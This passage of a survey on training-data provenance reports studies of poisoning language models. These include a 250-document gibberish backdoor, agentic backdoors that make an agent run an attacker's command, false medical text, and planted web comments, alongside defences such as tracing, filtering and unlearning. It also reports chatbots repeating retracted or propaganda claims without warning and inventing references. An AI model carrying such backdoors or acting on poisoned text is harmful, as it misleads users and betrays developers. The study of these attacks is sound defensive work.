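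Such lists continue to decay. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes an unfinished CommonPool-style download in which 76.1% of the addresses processed so far had survived the download stage. *Theia* (2026) describes software for downloading a target of 100,000 images from a list of disaster photographs. The software had to guard against error pages disguised as images, and it replaced each failed link with another from the list. Two teams using this method a year apart would get different datasets, even if nobody had attacked either one.

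Curators can avoid the problem by storing copies of the images. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this, which is possible because its maintainers understand all the images to be in the public domain. If an image has to be removed, they replace it with a similar one from about 25 million others. Copyright prevents curators from storing most web images this way.

Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the snapshot weakness before the 2023 paper came out. In May 2025, the NSA guidance still described twice-monthly snapshots "at known times" and recommended randomising the order or delaying publication. If that description was current, the main weakness remained two years later.

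### Web crawls in 2025 and 2026

Language models get much of their knowledge from web crawls. The best-known public source is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that saves copies of web pages and publishes a new collection roughly every month. It stores the pages along with their hashes, so two developers who download the same collection get the same text. However, a page could already have been false when it was saved, because no curator has checked the pages. According to the NSA guidance, there is no original curated version to hash.

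In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for text from tools that people use to sabotage AI training. Some tools trap crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages. Another, Poison Fountain, serves plausible text and code that contain deliberate errors. In Common Crawl's collections from January to June 2026, they found 564 different documents from three websites running such tools. Before testing the archived pages further, they checked them against Common Crawl's hashes and confirmed that the archive had preserved the junk correctly.

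A list of known bad hashes wouldn't catch Poison Fountain either, because it generates new text for every request. All 14 of its pages in the archive were different from one another.

Developers also filter crawled text before training on it, but the filters mostly check its form. When three of the researchers examined 322 samples of Poison Fountain's output, they found errors in 68%. One was a fluent baseball report about the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. A public filter for training data passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95% of ordinary code from GitHub. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of its prose passed, depending on the filter. But the filters rejected the prose mainly because it looked like technical documentation, and some rejected real documentation even more often.

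Very little such text seems to have reached training data so far. The researchers found one page from a crawler trap among more than 443 million documents in two crawls' worth of FineWeb, a public training corpus made from Common Crawl. The three websites belonged to the tools' developers, so the study doesn't measure how much such text other websites serve.

Attackers don't even need a website of their own. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on someone else's page would end up in a training corpus. They multiplied three proportions:

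1. 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl had comments.
2. 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page.
3. 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for quality and language.

The result is about 0.13% of all pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share (0.067%) of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent public corpus. This estimate assumes that the attacker tries every page with comments and no website blocks the attempt. The researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites, so the true figure could well be lower. But a page's hash also covers its comments, and does not show that a stranger wrote part of the text.

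Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls. The NSA guidance suggests trusting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many websites. This makes an attack more expensive, but a caption that passes the test can still be wrong, because fifty news sites may all have taken it from the same agency. The test also rejects an accurate caption on a local museum's website if no other site has used the picture.

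## Experiments that planted text in training data

Text that strangers plant on the web does harm only if it changes a model trained on it. To test whether it does, researchers plant a known number of documents in a training corpus and then examine the model. In one 2025 study, 250 documents gave models a hidden fault. In another, models gave more harmful answers when false medical statements made up a tiny share of their training data.

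### A hidden fault from 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran what was then the largest experiment of this kind. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Their trigger was a short phrase that made a model produce gibberish when it otherwise wrote normally. They chose gibberish partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

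The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each corpus at random positions. This gave 24 combinations, and they trained three models for each, 72 in total.

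The researchers tested a model by having it continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measuring the perplexity of the output. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, so it is very high for gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

Models of all four sizes reliably acquired the backdoor with 250 planted documents, but none did with 100. The perplexity figures below are approximate readings from the charts Anthropic published with its summary of the study, and the shares for the two middle sizes are calculated from the average document length.

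| Parameters | Tokens read | Share of tokens in the 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The planted documents' share of the training data fell more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, yet the backdoor did not get weaker. With 500 planted documents, the curves for the four model sizes largely overlapped.

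Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, instead of 250.

The researchers also took an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

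### When the share does matter

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could offset the dilution. The trigger is probably another reason, because if the phrase hardly ever appears in ordinary text, adding more ordinary text gives the model no evidence against what it learned about the phrase.

Damage that affects everything a model writes behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. If ε is the corrupted share of tokens, they found approximately

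perplexity with corruption / perplexity without it − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a are constants that change with the model's size and how long it trains. The damage therefore grows with the share. An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general has to plant more text as the corpus grows, which isn't true of someone planting the gibberish backdoor.

At the best setting for clean data, a small change to the parameters barely affects the error, just as a small step at the bottom of a valley barely changes your height. If corruption shifts the parameters in proportion to ε, the error should grow with ε², so the exponent a should be 2. In the experiments, a was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues show that this can happen if rare examples contain much of the information in the data, but they present this explanation as a hypothesis for real language models.

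### Does the backdoor survive later training?

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and 13 billion parameters is small for a 2026 model. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, that model's backdoor slowly weakened.

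In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor could make an agent issue a command chosen by the attacker, a more dangerous behaviour. They planted text in 0.1% of a pretraining corpus, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted a success if it issued the attacker's command at least once.

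| Parameters | Trigger that can occur in ordinary requests | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Models of all three sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the increase comes from the size of the model. The experiment doesn't show whether the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training data, because neither changed.

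Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. The planted text also had no noticeable effect on general ability. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

These results don't support applying the figure of 250 to harmful actions. The planted 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500 documents, the largest model still issued the command for 1.4% of prompts with the rare trigger, but that rate comes from a single training run. A run with 50,000 documents gave 0.8%, so the differences at these low levels are mostly noise.

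In another 2026 experiment, by contrast, larger models kept less of a planted preference after post-training. Graf and colleagues, who also estimated how often planted comments reach a corpus, trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before post-training, the preference was about equally strong at every model size. Afterwards, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

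The two results may be compatible. A preference between companies has no trigger, so it affects ordinary answers, which post-training modifies. Clean post-training examples hardly ever contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them may not remove the backdoor. But the experiments also used different training methods and measured success differently, and nobody has yet run both tests on the same models.

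Even a backdoor with a trigger doesn't always survive later training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one planted during fine-tuning. Altering 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) was enough to make it work on more than 90% of prompts with the trigger. Later training on clean pairs of better and worse answers stopped such a backdoor from working. But in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the same type of training barely changed the success rate, from 92.0% to 91.3%. Developers therefore can't count on post-training to undo the effects of poisoned data.

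### False medical statements

Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack by adding false medical information, instead of a trigger, to a popular training dataset, according to PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of their *Nature Medicine* article. NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the senior researcher Eric Oermann is a neurosurgeon, says the dataset was the Pile and an AI model wrote the false text. One example was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

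Corrupting 0.001% of the training data increased the models' harmful completions by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models. This effect is much weaker than that of the gibberish backdoor, but it needs no trigger, so a patient or doctor could encounter it by asking an ordinary question.

The models' scores on standard benchmarks did not change. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions, so a model can score well while repeating a falsehood about a treatment the questions don't cover. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 article, concludes that benchmark scores cannot be the main sign that a medical model is safe. It recommends also comparing the model's output with medical knowledge bases.

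### Checking answers against a reference

Alber and colleagues built a check of this kind. Their software compares a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of relationships between medical concepts, such as which drug treats which disease. It flags any statements the graph doesn't support. Unlike a hash, this check tests the content of a statement, regardless of who wrote it.

In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful output, a figure known as its sensitivity or recall. The review also gives an F1 score of 85.7%. This score combines recall with precision, the share of flagged outputs that really are harmful:

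F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Solving for precision gives about 80%. For every 1,000 harmful outputs, the check would catch 919, miss 81 and wrongly flag about 225 harmless ones.

In a hospital, false alarms could make up a much larger share of all alarms than in a test, because harmful answers should be rarer. If 1% of 100,000 answers were harmful and the check wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, it would raise 919 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones. Someone would have to review every alarm, or the system would have to withhold many good answers.

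The knowledge graph also has to be right. If it is out of date, the check may flag a correct statement about a new treatment and accept a statement recommending an abandoned one. The jurisdiction premise applies here too, since the reader has to believe that the graph's maintainers are an authority on medicine. But judging one well-maintained reference is far easier than judging whoever wrote millions of web pages. Unlike checking the corpus, checking output can also catch a false answer whatever caused it.

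This approach works best where experts have already written down most of the relevant facts. No comparable database lists when county bridges opened, and one built from archive records would probably give 1932 for the clerk's bridge.

### Looking for 250 documents among 250 million

A developer might hope to find planted documents by reading part of the corpus. Suppose the corpus has 250 million documents and 250 of them are planted, or one in a million. The chance that a random sample of n documents contains at least one is

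1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n

| Documents read | Planted documents in the sample, on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |

An auditor who reads 100,000 documents thus has a 90% chance of finding nothing, and would be wrong to conclude that the corpus is clean. Reading three million at a minute each would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. The calculation also assumes the auditor recognises a planted document on sight. Gibberish is easy to spot, but a false statement about a drug may look like any other sentence in a medical article.

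A perfect log of all 250 million documents wouldn't improve these odds. The planted documents would pass every check, as the clerk's record did, and the log wouldn't show that they were planted.

#### How good a filter has to be

An automatic filter can scan the whole corpus, but Hu and colleagues argue that it would need near-perfect recall because so few planted documents are enough. For the gibberish backdoor, the recall needed depends on how many documents the attacker plants. Since 100 documents failed in every model, removing 150 of the 250 would probably be enough, a recall of only 60%. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant more. To leave only 100, the filter would have to catch 96% of 2,500 planted documents, or 99.6% of 25,000.

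Wrongly removing some clean text is a smaller problem. A filter that discarded 0.1% of 250 million clean documents would still leave 249.75 million. The main difficulty is recognising planted text that looks ordinary.

#### Testing a batch by training on it

A developer could also train a small model on a suspicious batch and see what it learns. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can give false reassurance. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets an obsolete one from an 1838 book. Trained on these examples alone, the model answered only 8.1% of Michael's general questions in a 19th-century style. When the researchers added 20,000 clean examples, in which users with other names got current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed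 low for everyone else.

Their explanation is that every request in the planted batch is about birds and also comes from Michael, so either could be the cue for old-fashioned answers. The model mostly associates those answers with birds, so it doesn't carry the style over to other subjects. The clean examples also ask about birds but get modern answers, so the name better explains the old-fashioned ones.

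The number of planted examples still mattered when they were mixed with clean data. In a control run with a second model, 100 planted examples in a training set of the same size produced the old style in only 7.7% of answers, compared with 77.3% for 600. But an auditor who tests a batch alone may miss its effect in a mixture. A good provenance record helps because it lists the other data in the mixture, so the auditor can repeat the test with that data included.

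### From one planted document to the others

Provenance records become much more useful once somebody has found a planted document. The developer can use the log to see which website, account or supplier it came from and when it was collected, then look up everything else from that source. If 180 of the 250 documents came from one website, finding one of them would let the developer remove all 180. That would leave 70 in the corpus, fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments. If the attacker used 250 unrelated websites, the same search would find only the document the developer already had.

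The developer can also use the log to identify every model trained on the planted documents, and every later model built on one of those, if it recorded which version of the corpus each model was trained on. Without such records, it would have to test all its models for a trigger it may not know.

Permanence helps here because an attacker can delete a web page but not the developer's copy. Anthropic makes a related argument for publishing the 250-document study. It says that knowing about the danger should help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to choose their documents first and defenders can then inspect both the corpus and the model. Defenders need the text itself for this inspection. If a log holds only hashes, they can use it to confirm that a document was in the corpus, but not to search for similar documents.

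#### Starting from a bad answer

Often a developer will first notice a model's strange output, without knowing which document caused it. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, trace unsafe computer code written by a model back to planted examples in its fine-tuning data. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model describes what makes the reported code unsafe, ignoring details such as variable names.
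2. A search program finds the 500 training files most similar to the unsafe code.
3. The language model reads each of the 500 and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

In most tests, the researchers hid 20 planted files among 80,000 clean ones. The method missed at most 3% of the planted files on average, while Poison Forensics, a tracing method from 2022, missed between 17% and 89%. A search cost about 33 cents. After the researchers removed the traced files, the attack worked at most 3% of the time.

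The method also wrongly flagged 40 clean files in one test, or about two for each planted file. This matters little if the developer only deletes them, but it would matter a great deal if the developer blamed their authors. Gao and colleagues also warn that someone could submit a fake report to get harmless data removed, and recommend that a person review reports before any data is removed.

Searching by similarity works here because the unsafe output resembles the code the model learned it from. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) instead compared what happens inside the model, and found planted examples with nearly 100% precision. But one in 20 of its 5,000 examples was planted, which makes for a much easier search than finding one in a million.

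Tracing is harder when the harm looks nothing like its cause. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tried to trace such advice back to the insecure code. They calculated each training example's gradient, which describes how learning from the example would change the model, and scored the example by comparing its gradient with those of the harmful answers. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for one model but only 60.4% for another, where guessing would give 50%.

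Scores like these are too weak to show that any single example is harmful, but they can still guide a broad clean-up. The researchers scored all 939,343 examples in a public fine-tuning dataset in about an hour and removed the most suspicious 20%. Models trained on the rest were harder to trick into harmful answers and largely kept their abilities. The success rate of one attack fell by up to 22%. The drawback was the loss of about 188,000 examples, most of which probably looked harmless.

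### Repairing the model

Deleting a planted document from the corpus doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The most thorough repair is to retrain the model from scratch without the planted text, but this works only if the developer has found enough of it. *Potion* (2024) shows that a retrained model can learn the trigger again when some planted examples remain in the data.

In the gibberish experiments, 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor. If an attacker planted 500 and the developer found half of them, the remaining 250 would be enough to create it again. If the attacker planted 250 and the developer found 100, the outcome would be uncertain, because nobody tested 150. Repeating the search on the retrained model is therefore worthwhile, and the provenance record lets the developer confirm which documents the second training run left out.

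Machine unlearning adjusts the existing model to remove the influence of particular examples, which takes less computation than retraining. *Delta-Influence* (2024) starts from a single affected test example, traces the training data responsible, and then applies unlearning. *MUBox* (2025) compared several unlearning methods on image classifiers and found that how well they removed the effects of poisoning varied greatly with the type of attack and the setting. When the number of mislabelled training images rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy on ordinary images. These tests assumed that the developer had already identified the poisoned data.

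## False text from known sources

Attackers who plant text usually want to hide where it came from, but developers also train on false text whose origin anyone can look up. Some of it comes from honest mistakes in scientific journals, and some from websites that spread falsehoods on purpose.

### A laboratory technique that doesn't exist

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that sounds like a laboratory technique. Scanning electron microscopy is real, and so are vegetative cells, which are bacteria that are growing instead of dormant as spores.

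*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers printed in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* in the 1950s. The software that digitised the pages read across the gap between two columns and joined "vegetative" on the left to "electron" on the right. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers withdrawn research, reproduces a 1959 page that is the likely source in *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. The page's left column is about bacterial cell walls, and its right column describes an experiment that used an electron microscope.

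The phrase may also have come from a translation error. It appeared in the English abstracts and captions of two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, and the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. A translator could easily have confused them without seeing the old journal.

In November 2022, a Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym pointed out the phrase on PubPeer, a forum for criticizing published papers. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it. Springer Nature had retracted one of them, mainly over other problems such as compromised peer review. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in another paper, saying it was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although that paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

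A signature or hash of the digitised text would not have revealed the error, because it arose during digitisation, before there was a file to sign or hash. With a detailed provenance record that included the page image and the name of the scanning software, a developer could still have reread the page and then checked other two-column pages that the same software had processed.

### Which models had learned the phrase

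Snoswell and colleagues had several language models continue snippets of the 1950s papers. GPT-2 and BERT, two early models, did not produce the phrase. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, produced it consistently. GPT-3.5 gave it 2.2 times the probability of the next most likely continuation, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what the developers had disclosed about their training data and concluded that the models had most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl.

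The test is good evidence that GPT-3 had learned the phrase, but weaker evidence of when the phrase entered the data. GPT-3 is more than 100 times as large as GPT-2, and larger models memorize more of the rare text in their training data, so GPT-2 may have been trained on the phrase without retaining it. The test also doesn't show that chatbots put the phrase into the later papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, suspects that they did, but people copying from one another's papers would also have spread it.

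Removing the phrase from training data is harder than finding it in a model. Common Crawl takes up millions of gigabytes, which few people outside large companies can search, and most developers don't disclose exactly what they train on. A developer could delete every document that contains the phrase, but as Snoswell and colleagues point out, this would also delete articles explaining that the phrase is nonsense. Those articles are probably the best way for a newer model to learn about the mistake. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 came out before most of these articles appeared.

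Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* notes that the completion test is also limited to errors researchers already know about. The phrase was unusually easy to notice. If the scanning software had misread 1933 as 1938, the result would have looked like any other date.

### Retracted papers without their retractions

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice and normally leaves the paper in its archive, linked to the notice. A copy of the paper made before the retraction can't include the notice, and a later copy won't if it contains only the article's text.

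Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models. The collection contained about 12,200 of them, nearly a third. For an estimated 79% of these, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

These figures are estimates. Gracia matched papers by title and year, and 145 of 150 sampled matches were correct. The 79% comes from that sample. A single AI model, Claude, did the reading, and a person reviewed only a few examples from other parts of the study. Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool.

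Gracia timestamped the plan for each step on the Bitcoin blockchain to make the study more credible. For three steps, the timestamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so only Gracia's own logs show that the plan came first. The timestamps for the other steps prove that the plan came first, but they can't show whether Claude read the papers correctly.

A retracted paper can also be true. Among the matched papers, retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. A plagiarised measurement may be accurate, so a developer who deletes every retracted paper will remove some true findings. Most of those findings should still be available in the original papers.

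### Whether models warn their users

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 widely discussed articles, 30 times each. Most of the articles had been retracted, and the rest had been corrected or criticised. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

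The researchers then took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. One claim was that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah. The species was based on a single forged fossil, and the journal had retracted the article in 2012. The model was more cautious about claims on Covid-19 treatments and vaccines, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to be careful about public health.

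A model might be able to identify a retraction but not mention it unless asked. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) therefore asked three models directly about 161 prominent retracted articles, giving them the title and abstract but no web access. They identified only 12% to 18% as retracted. They wrongly described about 0.1% of valid articles as retracted, so their correct answers weren't guesses. But their explanations were often wrong even when their answers were right.

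Chatbots that can search the web could check whether a paper has been retracted, but they don't do so reliably. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of nine free tools, each given five questions about each of 15 retracted articles. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight of the articles. Three tools made for research did so for none. The scoring was strict, since calling an article "heavily criticized" without saying that it was retracted counted as wrong. The tests ran between June and September 2025, so current tools may do better.

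Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, gave three chatbots the conclusions of 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 47. Grok 3 used retracted papers in 69 answers (53 according to another passage in the article) and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 answers.

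The questions practically asked for the retracted papers, so naming one was not a mistake in itself. What matters is how often a warning came with it, which was 64% of the time for ChatGPT-4o and 46% for Grok 3, using the higher count. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a different score for AI systems that do research:

score = 1 − (retracted works cited as support without a warning / all works cited as support)

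The paper estimates that a system citing broadly from the literature would often score about 0.998 because retractions are rare, so a careless system would look almost perfect. Dividing by the number of retracted works cited would separate careful systems from careless ones much better.

Chatbots can also make the opposite mistake and distrust a valid paper because of who wrote it. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an experiment in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. Joachim Boldt, who has more retractions than any other researcher, wrote 100 of them, half of which had been retracted. The other 32 were by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's valid papers as retracted,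 but only about 4.5% of his namesakes' papers. They seem to have relied partly on the author's reputation.

### How a correction can reach the model

Laws have the same problem as scientific papers. The European Union corrects mistakes in its laws by publishing a separate notice, called a corrigendum, and leaves the original publication unchanged. For example, the French version of a 2002 directive required certain records to be kept for at least one year, and a corrigendum changed this to two. Gracia searched a legal training dataset for 2,082 such errors and found 1,989 of them (95.5%) still uncorrected.

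Gracia also asked five models 59 questions about corrected passages. Most answers matched neither version, but of the 127 that matched one, 45% gave the error. This doesn't prove that the models learned the errors from that dataset. Gracia found that a model trained on a collection that included the dataset showed no greater preference for the uncorrected text than the model it was built from.

The models did much better when the correction came with a label. When they saw both versions of a passage without labels, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When each version had its date and a note identifying it as the original or the corrigendum, the four larger models chose the corrected one at least 99% of the time, and the smallest did so 65% of the time.

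Two accidents in the retraction studies suggest that models can recognise a retraction when the text they are given states it. Three articles in Thelwall's set of supposedly valid papers had "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and the models recognised this in eight of nine cases when they had the full text. In the earlier study, Thelwall and colleagues mistakenly submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts. The model gave those articles about one star out of four, although most of the others got at least three.

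In all these cases the label was in the prompt. Gracia did not test whether labels in training data would work as well, and a model could learn a paper's claims without connecting them to the label. Even so, a correction has little chance of working unless it gets that far, which takes four steps:

1. The correction identifies the exact document it applies to, for example by its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to papers.
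2. Every copy of the document keeps that identifier.
3. The developer looks up the identifier shortly before training.
4. The developer deletes the document, replaces it, or adds the correction to the text itself.

Publishers already do the first step fairly well. Crossref, the organisation that registers most papers' DOIs, distributes a public list of retractions, and OpenAlex, a free index of research, had flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers in one of Gracia's samples. A hash would be a poor substitute for a DOI here, because a copy converted from PDF to plain text has a different hash.

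Text that repeats a paper's findings is much harder to correct. More than half of those 397 papers were cited in works published at least a year after the retraction. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) found 833 retracted papers cited on 900 Wikipedia pages, though some of those pages may discuss the retraction. If a page keeps its references, a developer can check them against the list of retractions, but this check misses text that repeats the claim without citing the paper.

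### Propaganda from the Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It began in April 2022 and had spread at least 207 false claims by early 2025, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The German broadcaster DW cites an estimate that the network's core sites publish more than 10,000 articles a day, although some of its pages get only about 1,000 visitors a month. That mismatch is one reason to suspect that the operators write more for search engines and AI models than for people.

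In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, published an audit of ten chatbots. It questioned them about 15 false stories from the Pravda network, according to the Ukrainian news site UNITED24 Media. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of their answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in 18.2%. Seven of the ten chatbots cited specific Pravda articles as sources.

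The 33.5% comes from questions about stories that NewsGuard chose because the network had spread them, so it is weak evidence of how chatbots answer ordinary questions on the war in Ukraine. In NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), covering May, chatbots failed on the network's claims 24% of the time, counting non-responses as failures. If the unclear answers in March also count as failures, the earlier rate was about 52%. The chatbots may have improved, or the questions may have been easier.

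Academic researchers who ran their own audit later in 2025 found a much smaller problem. About 5% of the answers they collected repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. The researchers attributed these cases mainly to "data voids", topics that few reliable sources have covered. They described their audit as preliminary and narrow.

The two audits don't necessarily contradict each other. If the network invents a story about a secret laboratory in a small town, reliable newspapers have no reason to report that the laboratory doesn't exist. For a while, a chatbot that searches for the story may find only the false pages. A search about a major battle, by contrast, returns thousands of other reports. NewsGuard chose its questions from the network's false stories, which probably include many that no one else had covered. If these data voids are the main cause, publishing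 reliable accounts of neglected subjects would help more than hunting for manipulated models.

### Live search or training

Neither audit shows that the network's articles changed what models learned in training. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* attributes NewsGuard's results to training data, but NewsGuard had mentioned search results as well as web crawlers, and it tested only the chatbots' answers. When a chatbot links to a particular Pravda article, it most likely found the article by searching the web.

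Researchers testing the effect of training would have to switch off web search, as Thelwall did for retracted papers. Ideally they would also compare models trained with and without the network's articles. The planting experiments make such an effect plausible, but they don't show that this network has had it.

A company that blocks the network in its chatbot's web search can stop new citations the same day, but removing the articles from a training corpus helps only models later trained on that corpus.

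### When knowing the source is enough

Provenance is very useful against a consistently unreliable publisher, because a developer can exclude everything it publishes without judging each article. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026) trained a model for 34 European languages. To keep out Russian propaganda, they removed blacklisted websites, drawing on the work of bodies such as Latvia's media regulator.

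After applying the blacklists, the researchers still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text, so they sorted that text into 200 groups by topic and discarded the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. These probably included accurate reporting by independent Russian journalists, and losing it could leave the model with data voids of its own.

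Blacklists also need regular updates. NewsGuard counted about 150 Pravda sites, but another group cited by DW has identified more than 180 suspected ones. False claims can also reach a model through a website that developers wouldn't normally block. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes Wikipedia editors using the network's pages as sources. A filter that checks only where each document came from would accept those articles. A developer who also checked the articles' references could find the Pravda links and review the sentences that depend on them.

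Excluding Springer Nature and Elsevier from the training data makes no sense as a way to keep out "vegetative electron microscopy". They publish enormous numbers of sound papers, and dropping them all to remove a few bad ones would make the model much worse. Their reputation is a good reason to include their papers, but it also gets the faulty ones included, so somebody has to check the text itself. The Problematic Paper Screener, an automated tool that searches 130 million articles every week for suspicious phrases, now searches for this one. Retraction Watch reports that the tool had flagged 78 papers in one Springer Nature journal, where the Russian chemist first noticed the phrase.

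## Proving where a hospital record came from and what a model was trained on

A developer who doubts a published paper can look it up on the publisher's website, but can't do the same for a medical record because it is private. Allen and colleagues discuss a company that trains a diagnostic model on health records sent in by patients. A patient called Alice logs in to her hospital's website, downloads her record as a PDF and sends it to the company. The company can't tell whether she edited the file first or made it up.

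The hospital could sign each record, but ordinary web servers don't have the software to do this. The survey therefore proposes an oracle that lets Alice prove where her record came from without the hospital's help. Outsiders would also need evidence that the company trained its model on the records it received.

### Why a secure connection leaves no evidence

Alice's browser connects to the hospital through TLS, the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". At the start, the hospital's server signs part of the exchange so the browser can check that it has reached the right server. The browser and the server then agree on new secret keys that both hold. For each later message, the server uses a shared key to compute a short code called an authentication tag. The browser computes the tag again, and if the two match, nobody altered the message on the way.

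The record's tag shows Alice that the record came from the hospital, because only she and the hospital hold the key and she knows she didn't write the record. But the tag doesn't prove this to the company, because Alice could change "no asthma" to "asthma" and compute a matching tag herself. A recording of the session wouldn't help, since she could forge that too. The hospital's signature covers only the setup of the connection, not the record.

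### Town Crier and DECO

Town Crier and DECO both keep the shared key from Alice until it is too late for her to forge anything.
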